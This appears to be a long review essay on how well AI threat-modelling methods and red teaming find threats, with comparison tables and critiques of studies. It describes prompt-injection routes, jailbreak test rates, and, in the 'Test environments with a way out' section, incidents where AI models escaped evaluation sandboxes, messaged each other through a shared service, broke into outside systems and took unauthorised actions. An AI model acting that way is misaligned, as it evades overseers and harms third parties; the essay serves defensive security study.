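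One of the group's sample systems is an app that records meetings and sends the recordings to outside services that transcribe and summarise them. Users can share a summary with anyone who has an invitation code. The table gives the risk score, out of 9, for each weakness or threat the analysts listed.

| Weakness or threat | STRIDE | STRIDE with AI additions | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can guess an invitation code | 9 | 9 | – |
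| Log-in needs only a password | 5.3 | 5.3 | – |
| No limit on requests, so attackers can overload the app | 5.3 | 5.3 | 9 |
| No activity log | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| No check for confidential matter in recordings | 1.7 | 1.7 | – |
| No check on the output of the summary service | 4 | 4 | – |
| Biased summaries | – | 4 | – |
| Leak of the operator's instructions to the model | – | 6 | – |
| Unintended actions, such as requests to outside websites | – | 6 | – |
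| Prompt injection | – | – | 3 (three entries) |
| Bypass of the model's safety restrictions | – | – | 3 |
| Entries | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The worst weakness on the STRIDE list is the guessable code, which has nothing to do with AI. A stranger who guesses a code can read what a company discussed in a meeting. The MAESTRO analysis missed both this weakness and the weak log-in. Hattori concludes that MAESTRO assessed AI threats in detail but hardly assessed the system around the AI at all, and that a team should look for both kinds of threat at the same time.

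STRIDE with AI additions produced the most entries, but it starts from the same six categories as plain STRIDE, so it can hardly produce a shorter list. Its lead is also a little uncertain. The analysts' final list of nine entries includes the lack of input and output checks on the summary service as two weaknesses, but their working tables for this method record both checks as existing defences. Removing those two entries would leave seven.

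MAESTRO's six entries also cover fewer than six distinct threats, because three of them describe prompt injection by different routes. One of those routes is the most specific threat in the comparison. Someone at the meeting speaks an instruction aloud, the transcription service turns it into text, and the model that writes the summary misbehaves. The analysts who used STRIDE with AI additions named possible outcomes of such an attack, like a request to an outside website, and suggested filters against prompt injection, but did not describe how an attacker would carry it out.

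The risk scores are not a good common measure either. Overloading the app is a medium risk in both STRIDE analyses but the top risk in the MAESTRO analysis. For STRIDE, the group averaged three ratings (how easy a weakness is to exploit, how common it is and how easy it is to detect) and multiplied the average by the impact. For MAESTRO, they multiplied likelihood by impact. A team that fixes the top risk first would therefore replace the invitation codes after using STRIDE but limit the number of requests after using MAESTRO.

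The working group also applied MAESTRO to a travel agency's assistant, in which several AI agents plan trips, book hotels and flights, and pay for them. Six of the seven threats that the analysts listed were nearly the same as those for the meeting app, with identical scores, even though MAESTRO should be at its best on a system like this. The only new threat was false information from a booking service, which could make the assistant propose a trip that nobody can book. The analysts listed no threats in the layer for interactions between agents, and none involving payments. The similarity of the lists, despite the differences between the systems, suggests that the typical threats supplied with the method shaped the results more than the systems did. A team with more experience of AI agents might have filled the gaps.

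Hattori does not report how many hours each method took, but he describes what each requires. An overview, two diagrams and a table of the data were enough for both versions of STRIDE, while more detailed documents about how the AI works internally would have helped with MAESTRO. He adds that a group analysing AI threats needs at least one member with deep knowledge of AI security, or some teaching beforehand. In the discovery model, this means MAESTRO takes longer to set up.

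### Eight methods and a hundred legal obligations

*Beyond STRIDE*, a poster by Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) at Korea University and Samsung SDS, reports a far larger gain from additional methods. It starts from eight attributes that AI systems should have, such as security, privacy, fairness and transparency. The researchers reviewed 40 earlier studies and found none that covered more than two of these attributes. They therefore combined eight methods of analysis and compared the resulting requirements with the EU AI Act, in which they count 100 technical obligations.

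| | Requirements | Obligations covered |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE alone | 27 | 24% |
| Eight methods together | 103 | 98% |

These percentages measure how much of a law the requirements address, not how many threats the analysts found. STRIDE covered none of the obligations on transparency and human oversight, which is unsurprising because its questions are about attackers, and a company can fail to explain its system to customers without an attacker being involved. An obligation to protect a system against attack counts once, however many possible attacks the analysts found, so a company could address all 100 obligations and still overlook the hidden instruction in a customer's PDF.

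Adding 76 requirements covered 74 more obligations, so the diminishing returns of the discovery model don't appear here. This is probably because the researchers chose the methods to cover separate attributes, and the Act is one of the frameworks that include all eight. Each method therefore had a different part of the law to cover. Eight methods for finding attacks would overlap much more, as the three methods used on the e-mail system did.

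STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) comes from safety engineering. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent and work back to the actions that could cause them. Lee and colleagues used STPA to identify cases in which an AI agent harms the system's users through actions it has full permission to take. They say that threat-centred methods such as STRIDE miss these cases. The Software Engineering Institute's *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026) describes the use of a security version of STPA on AI systems.

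Legal coverage alone may be worth paying for if a company sells AI systems in Europe. But the poster gives no hours for any of the eight methods, so readers can't work out how long it took to find the 76 additional requirements. It also reports that the team came second out of 47 in a red teaming contest run by a Korean ministry, using attacks that correspond to threats in its analysis, though skilled attackers could have done as well without such an analysis.

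### People without security training

In all of these comparisons, researchers or security specialists applied the methods. Von der Assen and colleagues, by contrast, tested ThreatFinderAI on people with no security background. The system to be modelled was a real platform where hospitals and researchers share clinical data and train models. First, four experts in security, AI security and data science modelled it without the tool. They gathered threat information from industry reports and academic papers and found 44 threats to the platform.

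Seven other people then watched a video tutorial, received a description of the platform and used the tool to make their own threat models. Two were data scientists, three had degrees in software or information systems, one was a pharmacist and one a lawyer. The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats: both data scientists, one of the software graduates and the pharmacist.

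The pharmacist's success is the most interesting and most suspicious result, because this participant had trouble identifying the platform's assets and admitted to a limited understanding of how AI systems are built. The knowledge must have come from the tool, whose catalogue contained 96 threats, including all 44 the experts had found. If a diagram brought up the entire catalogue, a user who accepted every suggestion would reach 100% coverage with 46% precision, without analysing anything. Von der Assen and colleagues note that users still have to discard less relevant threats, but they do not report how many irrelevant ones each person kept.

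The test therefore shows that people can recognise threats in a list, which is easier than thinking of them. Such a list helps a company with no security staff. But the test doesn't show that drawing the system helped. To find out, the researchers could have given one group the 96 threats on paper with no diagram and another group a blank sheet, and timed both. They had no such groups and report no times.

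They also used the tool at a law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters for its clients. An expert in the firm's field helped choose confidentiality as the main goal and customer data as the main asset. A cloud architect then drew the new system and filtered the tool's suggestions accordingly. This left six threats, then three after the architect removed those that arise only during model development. The firm already knew about one of the three. The other two were that customer data could leak through the prompt and that sensitive data could appear in a letter.

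A diagram, a catalogue and two rounds of filtering are a lot of work to find two threats, and the firm's lawyers might well have named both in a short discussion. The filters could also have removed a serious threat. The architect set aside the case files that the model reads from an outside service because they were not critical to the firm, but an opposing party who can add a document to a case file can hide an instruction in it. eSTRIDE's pruning could also remove a serious threat in this way.

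The firm got more out of the next step, in which the tool uses estimates of frequency and damage to simulate a range of losses. The expected loss from departing customers was 13 times that from data protection fines. The inputs were experts' guesses, but a firm can use even a rough ratio to decide which problem to discuss first. It could also run the same calculation on threats identified by brainstorming.

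### Tests of a threat that is already on the list

Karagjaur (2025) appears to measure completeness directly in a University of Tartu master's thesis, *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*. He reviewed 45 sources and grouped 24 attack variants by the asset they target. To validate this threat model, he applied it to Mistral Small 3.1, a language model that anyone can download, and calculated a completeness of 0.93.

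His threat model has seven system assets, such as the input interface and the processing hardware. He gave each asset one point if he could identify it in the Mistral system and half a point if he could identify only part of it, for a total of 6.5 out of 7. This score doesn't measure the share of threats found, so somebody who forgot half of all known attacks could get the same one.

He lost the half point on the training system because he found documentation for fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) but not for the original training. He then treated threats to the training system as inapplicable. A team could easily make the same mistake. A lack of documentation is a reason for more concern about tampering during training.

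Karagjaur also tested one of the 24 variants, the jailbreak, in which a user words a request so that the model ignores its safety rules. He took 100 prompts from a public collection and discarded 27 that needed an image. Of the remaining 73 prompts, 57 produced harmful output, and 51 still did so with the supplier's safety setting switched on. These results are more useful to a developer than the word "jailbreak" on a list because they show that the obvious fix barely works. Zambare and colleagues also tested attacks after applying MAESTRO to their network-monitoring agent. They replayed network traffic to overload the agent and altered the log file that serves as its memory, and both attacks degraded its performance.

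Such tests confirm that a threat is valid, which raises confidence in an analysis's precision, but they don't measure its coverage because the testers chose their attacks from the list they were testing. Jailbreaks were well known long before this thesis, and a brainstorming team could have run the same 73 prompts.

### Risks that people drew before seeing any suggestions

The closest thing to an unaided baseline comes from research on AI risk in general, which covers harms such as bias and lost jobs as well as attacks. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that ranks 2,034 past incidents by how closely they match a new AI product, then adds invented scenarios, risk ratings and possible countermeasures.

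They tried it on 21 graduate students and researchers who knew AI well, in sessions of 90 minutes to two hours. Each participant chose or invented a product. Before seeing any suggestions, the participants drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks and explained their thinking aloud. They then explored the incidents, revised their diagrams if they wished, and rated their plans from before and after exploring the incidents.

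Some first attempts resemble the whiteboard for the e-mail assistant. One participant, working from intuition, had written only "bias, misinformation, and job displacement". Another began with technical risks and later added ethical and governance concerns. A third said the incident reports had given them reasons to justify a rating, instead of a gut feeling. On average, participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 points, including completeness, concreteness and confidence. They were less sure they had become better at setting priorities.

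Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no control group. People who have just spent an hour on a product will probably produce a better second plan even without a tool, and few will rate their own revision below the original. A fair control group would spend the same time thinking and revising without the tool. Greater confidence isn't necessarily a benefit either, as the fault-tree experiments showed.

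Tang and colleagues also do not report how many risks each diagram contained. They collected both versions from every participant, so assessors who didn't know which came first could still count the valid risks and check how specific they were. Even without a control group, this would be stronger evidence than self-ratings. The first diagrams would also show what an unaided person produces in a few minutes.

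The participants also thought of things that the tool lacked. It originally compared products and incidents on eight features, such as the type of technology and the target users. While still drawing their first diagrams, two people brought up vulnerable groups, which were not among the eight. Others later asked about the law in different countries, existing safeguards and how data is collected. The researchers added 13 features as a result. This case suggests that a team that starts with a catalogue and never asks an open question could miss something useful.

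### The circularity problem

It was hard to judge whether the additional features improved RiskLens. Tang and colleagues had trained the original ranking on relevance scores from GPT-4o, a language model. They then asked GPT-4o to compare the tool's suggestions with those of a simple text search, and it preferred the tool's in 212 of 246 cases. With the new features, and with new judging criteria drawn from the same participants' comments, it preferred the tool's in 224 of 245. In both rounds, the suggestions and the standard for judging them came from much the same source. One author's judgements agreed with GPT-4o's in 86% of a sample of 50 from the first round, which is somewhat reassuring, but someone outside the project would have been a better check.

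People who work from a catalogue will do well when a researcher scores them against that catalogue or one with similar contents, and most comparisons of threat modelling methods have some form of this problem. ThreatFinderAI's users chose from a list that contained every threat in the experts' reference list. Lee and colleagues chose their methods to cover attributes that the EU AI Act includes, then measured how well those methods covered the Act.

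A high coverage score in the comparison on the e-mail system would be easy to get. A person could cover all nine applicable OWASP headings by writing one sentence under each, which would take 45 minutes at five minutes a heading. By the researchers' measure, this would beat all three structured methods combined, even if the sentences were as empty as "the supplier might be hacked". Coverage of a short public list is therefore a poor reason to choose a long method, and is more useful as a warning when it is low, as it was here.

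A catalogue of threats can distort a comparison with brainstorming. Suppose a system has 30 threats and a catalogue lists 18 of them. The other 12 depend on details of the company, such as who may change a customer's records.

| | Listed threats found (of 18) | Unlisted threats found (of 12) | Coverage of the catalogue | Coverage of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method that uses the catalogue | 15 | 1 | 83% | 53% |
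| Brainstorming | 8 | 7 | 44% | 50% |

The gap between the two methods shrinks from 39 percentage points to three when the reference list includes every threat. A marker who accepts only listed threats would also count the brainstormers' seven unlisted threats as false positives. This would lower the brainstormers' precision to 53%, even though every threat they reported is real.

No researcher has the full list of 30, but one way to get closer to it is to pool the threats from every team, remove the names of the methods and ask independent assessors which threats are valid. The pool includes threats that only the brainstormers thought of, so it no longer favours the catalogue by design. It still excludes threats that every team missed, so every team's measured coverage will be too high. The assessors would first have to put all entries into the same format, since a finished attack scenario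 is easy to tell apart from a three-word phrase.

Another way to compare the methods is to use the rapid growth of MITRE ATLAS. Researchers could give one group last year's release and a diagram, give another group a blank sheet, and stop both after the same number of hours. They would then score each group on how well it identified the techniques that MITRE added later. Participants would need to be unfamiliar with the newer releases. This experiment would show whether a structured method helps people anticipate attacks that the catalogue does not yet list.

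## Threat lists tested against attackers and incidents

When the same analysts write a threat model and the reference list for judging it, any threat they overlook is missing from both, so their coverage looks complete. People who attack the system without having seen the list can find those threats. They also learn whether an attack works, whereas an assessor who only reads its description has to guess.

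In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) tested a threat model without such an opponent. Their framework is separate from Mauri and Damiani's method of the same name. They analysed a chatbot that answers questions about a fictional company's products and reads customers' e-mail, and rated prompt injection through the e-mails as a likely threat. They then put together 50 hostile prompts and sent each one three times. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time, and 15% of the time after the researchers added two defences.

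They conclude that the threat model "correctly predicted" the risk. But every prompt was an attempt to manipulate the AI model through text, so the test, like Karagjaur's jailbreak test, could not reveal threats missing from the threat model.

Outside attackers have blind spots too, and they may stop looking once they have found a way in. Their attacks are therefore an incomplete reference list, but its gaps don't come from the defenders' own blind spots.

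### A drone swarm and 21 attacks

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an exercise at the Software Engineering Institute in which one team defended an AI system and another planned attacks on it. The defenders used STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA. Both methods start from losses. Analysts then list the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. Next, they identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that cause a hazard when a person or component gives them, or fails to give them, in the wrong circumstances. The analysts ask how an attacker could bring these about only after they have identified them.

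For the e-mail assistant, one loss would be that a competitor learns a customer's orders. The hazard is a report that contains another firm's records, and the unsafe control action is passing such a draft to the report sender. The PDF with the hidden instruction could cause this, and so could an accidental mix-up of two customers. Limiting the records that the assistant can read would help against both. Walsh and colleagues also hold that accidents and attacks come from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent.

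The system in the exercise was a swarm of drones for watching the perimeter of a military base. An AI agent and a computer vision model handle much of the work, so one person can supervise all the drones. The attackers used a modified form of STPA-Sec because they did not know the design. They chose the losses they wanted to cause and worked out what any system of this kind must do, such as plan a mission, avoid obstacles and recognise what it should report. They then looked for attacks that would work against many possible designs. All five functions they deduced existed in the real system.

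| | Listed by the attackers | Also listed by the defenders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Hazards | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Attacks | 21 | 10 | 48% |

The attackers and defenders agreed completely on what could be lost, but the defenders had anticipated fewer than half of the ways to cause those losses. The one hazard they missed was a drone becoming uncontrollable. Missing a hazard this early can lead defenders to miss attacks too, because they look for attacks only under the hazards they have listed. Several of the attackers' ideas, such as jamming the radio link, could plausibly lead to an uncontrollable drone, though Walsh and colleagues do not trace which attacks the defenders missed for this reason.

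Of the 21 attacks, 20 were relevant to the system and 10 at least partly succeeded. Three of the 21 concerned the alert that a drone should raise when it sees an intruder. Disguising intruders as friendly troops failed because the defenders had given their own side machine-readable tags. Luring a drone off its route with ambiguous signals succeeded because the defenders had no countermeasure. The third attack used a printed pattern that stops the vision model from recognising a person. The defenders had considered countermeasures to it, but nobody could tell without a practical test whether they would work, which suggests that the outcomes were decided by discussion rather than by flying drones.

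Walsh and colleagues report that 11 attacks were unanticipated and that 10 had some success, but not how many were both. With fewer successes than unanticipated attacks, at least one unanticipated attack must have failed, and some of the anticipated ones may have worked.

Ten out of 21 gives an estimated coverage of 48%, within the 35% to 50% range that the overlap between teams suggests for the two vehicle companies' conventional systems. With so few attacks, the 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 68%, even if the attacks are treated as independent draws. Like the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, this one also depends on the two sides having searched independently. Both used the same theory, which probably led them to similar attacks and made coverage look better than it was. But the attackers were trying to get round the defences, so they had a reason to prefer attacks that the defenders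 would not expect, which would make coverage look worse than it was.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks. The defenders anticipated ten of the 21 attacks, but they might have done so without the method. The exercise shows how many attacks a structured method misses, but it had no brainstorming group to show how many the method adds. A third team could have brainstormed threats to the same design for an hour, and the organisers could have checked its list against the same 21 attacks. If that team had anticipated nine of them, the method would have added very little, and if it had anticipated three, quite a lot. Walsh and colleagues also don't report how many hours the defenders spent, so readers can't judge whether either gain would have been worth the time.

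### Telling red teamers where to look

What attackers find also depends on their instructions. In red teaming, people attack a system, or play its attacker, to find weaknesses. Organisers can let them try whatever they like, which resembles brainstorming, or assign each person a kind of failure to look for.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues tried the second approach at Google DeepMind in January 2024 (*STAR*, 2024). A program generated each instruction from a template with up to five parameters: the safety rule to break, how aggressive to be, the supposed use of the model, a topic of the tester's choice, and sometimes a demographic group to target. With these instructions, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a language model.

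The researchers compared the results with two earlier collections, from Anthropic and the hacker conference DEF CON, in which testers had more freedom. They also compared them with conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. Software sorted a sample from each source into 20 clusters by subject. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Source | Share in its three largest clusters | Share in the two largest clusters of user complaints |
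|---|---|---|
| STAR | 56% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 52% | 0.6% |
| DEF CON | 43% | 0.7% |
| Flagged by users | 55% | 44% |

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions did not produce broader coverage, although by this rough measure the DEF CON conversations were the most spread out and the Anthropic ones were about as concentrated as those from STAR. The subjects differed more clearly. The largest STAR clusters were about gender, race and medicine, as the instructions intended, while testers with open-ended instructions drifted towards subjects such as malicious requests, passwords and personal data.

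The last column shows that neither unstructured nor structured red teaming covered much of what users complained about most. The two largest clusters of complaints, one about advice and recommendations and the other about images and software, contain 44% of the conversations users flagged but only about 1% of any red team's. Part of the gap is because users complain about more than safety and the STAR testers could not upload files.

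Assigning the parameters at random did reveal that the model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about some combinations of race and gender, specifically women of colour, although neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference. A free search would struggle to find this pattern because it takes many comparable conversations about each combination.

Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not an experiment. The collections came from different testers with different tasks, so instructions are only one possible reason for the differences.

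Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, varied the instructions given to the same attacker, which was a language model rather than a person. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers and adapted each to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 sets. The broadest version named only a kind of harm, such as physical harm. The middle version named a subdivision of it, and the narrowest added one specific case. The attacker used each set for 100 attacks on each of five models.

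Excluding responses that failed for technical reasons, the attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the broadest wording, 16.1% with the middle one and 17.3% with the narrowest. The order was not the same for every kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

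These results do not justify a warning against checklists, even though a list of threat categories resembles the middle wording. Each cell of the table comes from a single description of a risk, so the dip in the middle could be due to the three subdivisions that the researchers happened to choose. The differences are also small, and a language model may respond to a heading quite differently from a person. Most importantly, the success rate does not measure coverage, because an attacker can achieve a high rate by repeating one trick that exploits a single weakness.

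Moving from one kind of harm to another changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for moving to another target model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red team can't certify the absence of harms that were left out of its instructions. Threat modelling has the same limit, as the missing branches of the fault trees showed.

*AutoPI* (2026) describes an automated attacker that works through a taxonomy of prompt injection techniques. It succeeded with 31 of 34 classes, while three less systematic rivals together succeeded with 28. Scoring by the number of classes favours a tool that works through the taxonomy, but the rivals succeeded with the three classes it missed.

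### Simple attacks on whole systems

The attacks in these red teaming studies were mostly conversations with a model. Walsh and colleagues name 20 attacks in the drone exercise. By a generous count, only seven of them targeted the AI models, and the others targeted sensors, radio links, batteries or the human operator's attention.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar from the much wider experience of Microsoft's red team, which covers more than 80 operations up to October 2024. It recommends starting from the harm an attack could do and working backwards to the ways of causing it, as STPA-Sec does. To choose the harms, the team asks what the system can do and where people will use it. The same language model poses a much greater risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write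 fiction.

For each attack, the team then records the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact, which is close to the specific form of a threat described earlier. The actor need not be hostile. In one operation, the testers played a user in distress to see how a chatbot would respond to someone who talks about self-harm. An analyst who considers only attackers would have no reason to include this user.

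Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked at least as well as attacks that use a model's internals to optimise an input. One vision model usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the same requests appeared in a picture. In a product that processes video, the serious weakness was an outdated software component with a well-known type of flaw. A team testing only the AI would have missed it, much as the MAESTRO analysis of the meeting app left out the guessable invitation code.

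Many of these flaws are in the part of Shostack's flaw space that takes little security expertise to find. That favours quick methods, because people at a whiteboard can probably think of hiding an instruction in a picture. But the team's most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses in different parts of a system, and finding such a combination requires knowing the system.

These lessons come from one team's experience. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate them with five cases but do not count how many weaknesses each technique exposed. A red team that tries simple attacks first will also find that simple attacks account for many of its successes.

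Other specialists doubt that most red teams think this broadly. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams often neglect practical threat modelling and should do it in a structured way to decide which risks to test first. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red teaming was originally an exercise in critical thinking but has narrowed to a search for flaws in individual models. If they are right, many red team results are a poor test of a threat model, because the attackers never try most of the system.

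### Test environments with a way out

In July and August 2026, AI developers and a government institute disclosed incidents in which AI models were the attackers. All the incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Evaluators switch off some safeguards to see what the model can do, and usually rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep it away from real systems.

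OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which the company's models escaped a sandbox in July and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The accompanying technical report lists the risks that the sandbox's controls were supposed to address, and the first is unauthorised or uncontrolled outbound network traffic. OpenAI had therefore thought of the threat in general terms.

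More specific assumptions failed. OpenAI relied on an internal service to give the models software packages and nothing else, and it intended models working on separate tasks to stay isolated from one another. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the service had flaws that nobody knew about, and the models used it to reach the internet and exchange messages. In its report, OpenAI warns of attack paths that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately", which is also the main worry about methods that examine a system element by element.

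"A model could reach the internet" is a vague threat, like "customer data leaks" on the whiteboard. Most people who run such tests would think of it within minutes. A specific version would have included the shared service and the possibility that the models would work together, so the engineers would have known what to change. But the list of risks comes from a report that OpenAI wrote after the incident, and a threat model dated before the incident would be better evidence of what the company had foreseen.

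Some of the missing details became available before the attack. In late May, an OpenAI team saw models exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. If the company had updated a threat model after each such observation, it might have connected the May observation to the July incident, whichever method had produced the first version.

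Outside reviewers have not settled the question. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the weeks when the company could have revised its assumptions.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that the company's models had reached the internet during tests and gained access to the systems of three organisations. Its later *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to wrong settings in another party's test environment, which should have been closed. This doesn't settle whether a threat model had covered the case, because a team can list "the environment may have the wrong settings" and still fail to check them.

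In the same post, Anthropic mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Evaluators there had deliberately given a model internet access, and it took actions they had not authorised. There was no isolation to fail, and the evaluators apparently relied on the model to keep to its task.

Anthropic writes that its own pre-release auditing also "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe, meaning behaviour this far from what the developers intended. The company has since added tests for such behaviour, including a task with faulty settings and no legitimate solution. Threat lists often grow this way, one incident at a time, which helps against repeats of past incidents but not against new kinds.

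### Hindsight

Hindsight makes it easy to conclude that a few days with STRIDE would have prevented the incident in OpenAI's test environment. Anyone who draws a diagram of that environment today will put the package service in the middle, notice that many models connect to it, and ask whether one model could leave a message there for another. STRIDE includes suitable questions under tampering and information disclosure.

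This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists behind the fault-tree experiments, demonstrated it in the 1970s. People who knew how a historical conflict had ended gave that ending a higher probability than people who did not know.

Even when a method could have listed a threat, a team using it might still have missed that threat. Applying STRIDE to a small company's e-mail system produced 166 questions, and a large research environment would produce far more. An analyst working in April would have had no reason to spend longer on the package service than on a hundred other parts. The median student team found only 26% of the threats, even with STRIDE's threat trees to consult. A team can also ask the right question and answer it wrongly, as the STRIDE team at the truck maker did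 with repudiation.

The same caution applies to brainstorming. Someone in a brainstorming session could have suggested that the models might communicate with one another, but in hindsight it is just as easy to believe that someone would have.

Claims about safeguards need similar care. OpenAI reports that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But by the time it reported this, the company had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour in old records. It is hard to tell how much of that improvement is in the current system, or what the monitors in use in early July would have caught.

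Incidents are also a biased sample of threats, because they include only attacks that got past the defences and that somebody noticed. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest had gone undetected for about three months, and the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A threat that a team foresaw and prevented leaves no incident. Counting incidents therefore shows that threat models have gaps, but it can't show what share of threats they cover or which method leaves fewer gaps.

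A fairer test would use people who do not know what happened. Researchers could describe several test environments as they stood before any incident, including some where nothing went wrong, and have one group brainstorm while another uses a structured method for the same number of hours. Assessors would count how often each group named the failure that later occurred and how many other threats it rated as equally urgent, because a group that rates 300 threats as urgent will include the right one fairly often. The Hugging Face case is now too well known for this, so the researchers would need incidents that few people have heard of.

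## What practitioners report about time, cost and use

Hardly any of the studies of AI systems recorded how many hours an analysis took. People who run threat modelling sessions at work know how long an analysis takes and what happens to the results. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) reports on ten interviews with 13 such people, held between August 2022 and February 2023. All 13 had security roles, and they worked at seven organisations in energy, finance, transport, the marine sector and government, each with thousands of employees. They talked about software and infrastructure in general, not about AI.

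A session usually brings together the developers, the product owner (who decides what they build next) and an architect, with a facilitator from the security team. Testers, operations staff and information security officers seldom have time to attend. Incident responders, who see which attacks actually happen, attend even less often. *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023) reports from the same interviews that participants preferred sessions of about two hours, and would rather hold several short sessions than one of half a day, because teams get bored.

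These two-hour sessions are as long as the longest quick brainstorms and resemble them in other ways. Most organisations use STRIDE but let teams decide how, without requiring them to go through the table that matches diagram elements to threat categories. A session usually ends when nobody has anything new to add or the team has covered the whole diagram. Much of what large companies call threat modelling may therefore be a discussion that uses a diagram and six threat categories. The student teams in Scandariato and colleagues' study spent about six hours per person on STRIDE, three times as long as one of these sessions.

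One participant complained that the time STRIDE takes grows "exponentially" with the number of data flows. In the mapping used for the e-mail assistant, each new flow adds three questions, so the work should grow in proportion to the number of flows. It would grow faster if the team also asked how flows combine, since attacks like the hidden instruction in the PDF arise from those combinations.

Participants agreed that teams should revisit their threat models regularly, but most teams rarely update them. Security teams are also still working through a backlog of high-risk applications that are already in use, and design flaws are hard to correct at that stage.

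Newer surveys give a rough idea of how much threat modelling organisations do. Threat Modeling Connect's *2024-2025 State of Threat Modeling Report* reports that most of the more than 60 organisations that responded produce 10 to 100 threat models a year. STRIDE is the most common method, at 88%, though most companies combine it with parts of at least three others. A vendor of threat modelling software supports the group behind the survey. In a comment on Threat Modeling Connect's *The First-Ever State of Threat Modeling Report is Here*, a reader counts 73 complete responses and suspects selection bias, because most respondents already followed the group. Security Compass' *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025), also from a vendor, reports that fewer than half of the practitioners surveyed do formal threat modelling for every release.

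At $200 per person-hour, a two-hour session with four people costs $1,600, or $16,000 to $160,000 a year for 10 to 100 systems. If each system took the 25.1 person-hours that the students needed, the annual cost would be about $50,000 to $500,000. Comparable figures for AI systems are missing. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues note that little is known about how much effort the methods take in practice, and Jedrzejewski and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had validated methods for language-model applications in industry.

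### How the Dutch organisations judged the benefits

Many participants valued threat modelling for making developers more aware of security as well as for finding threats. They generally thought doing the analysis was more important than producing a detailed threat model. Participants reported one case in which threat modelling during the purchase of a system later prevented a ransomware attack.

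Participants found it very hard to measure whether threat modelling made their systems more secure. One called it "an article of faith". Another suggested checking whether a penetration test, in which testers try to break into the system, finds problems that the threat model missed. This would resemble the drone exercise, and a company that already pays for penetration tests could do it at little extra cost.

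The organisations also did little to ensure that anyone acted on the results. Follow-up depended mostly on the team and the product owner's priorities. If a team fixes half of the threats it finds, the cost per threat fixed is twice the cost per threat found. Shostack considers treating the decision to fix a threat as a sign that it was a good finding, but concedes that a company can have other reasons for not fixing a serious problem.

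Interviews can reasonably establish how long a meeting lasted or why people stopped attending, but they can't measure coverage, because participants can't report threats they didn't think of. Scandariato and colleagues' students found STRIDE fairly easy but missed most of the threats on the reference list. The ransomware story is also limited as evidence for structured threat modelling, since an hour of brainstorming before the purchase might have led to the same safeguard.

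The sample also leans towards people who like threat modelling. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, which paid for the study, supplied the contacts, and most interviewees actively promoted the practice. Verreydt and colleagues didn't speak to any organisation that had tried threat modelling and given it up. The participants had many complaints, so they probably weren't idealising the practice, but people who had abandoned it would know more about when it isn't worth the time.

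### Attacks that people name unprompted

How much a team finds in its first hour depends on what its members already know about attacks. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups that use machine learning. Each participant described a project, drew the steps from data to finished model, and talked about possible threats. The researchers brought up examples of attacks only after that.

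Of the 14 participants who returned a questionnaire, nine had doctorates and 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning. They did well on a machine learning test but knew few of the attacks on machine learning well. They also confused these attacks with ordinary security problems. For example, a participant might start a sentence talking about evasion (altered inputs) and end it talking about cryptographic keys.

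The confusion may do less harm than it seems, because an attacker can use a stolen key just as well as an altered input. The participants also had an advantage over most academic researchers, who study a model in isolation, because they thought about whole workflows with several components. Some of the most serious weaknesses Microsoft's red team found were outside the model.

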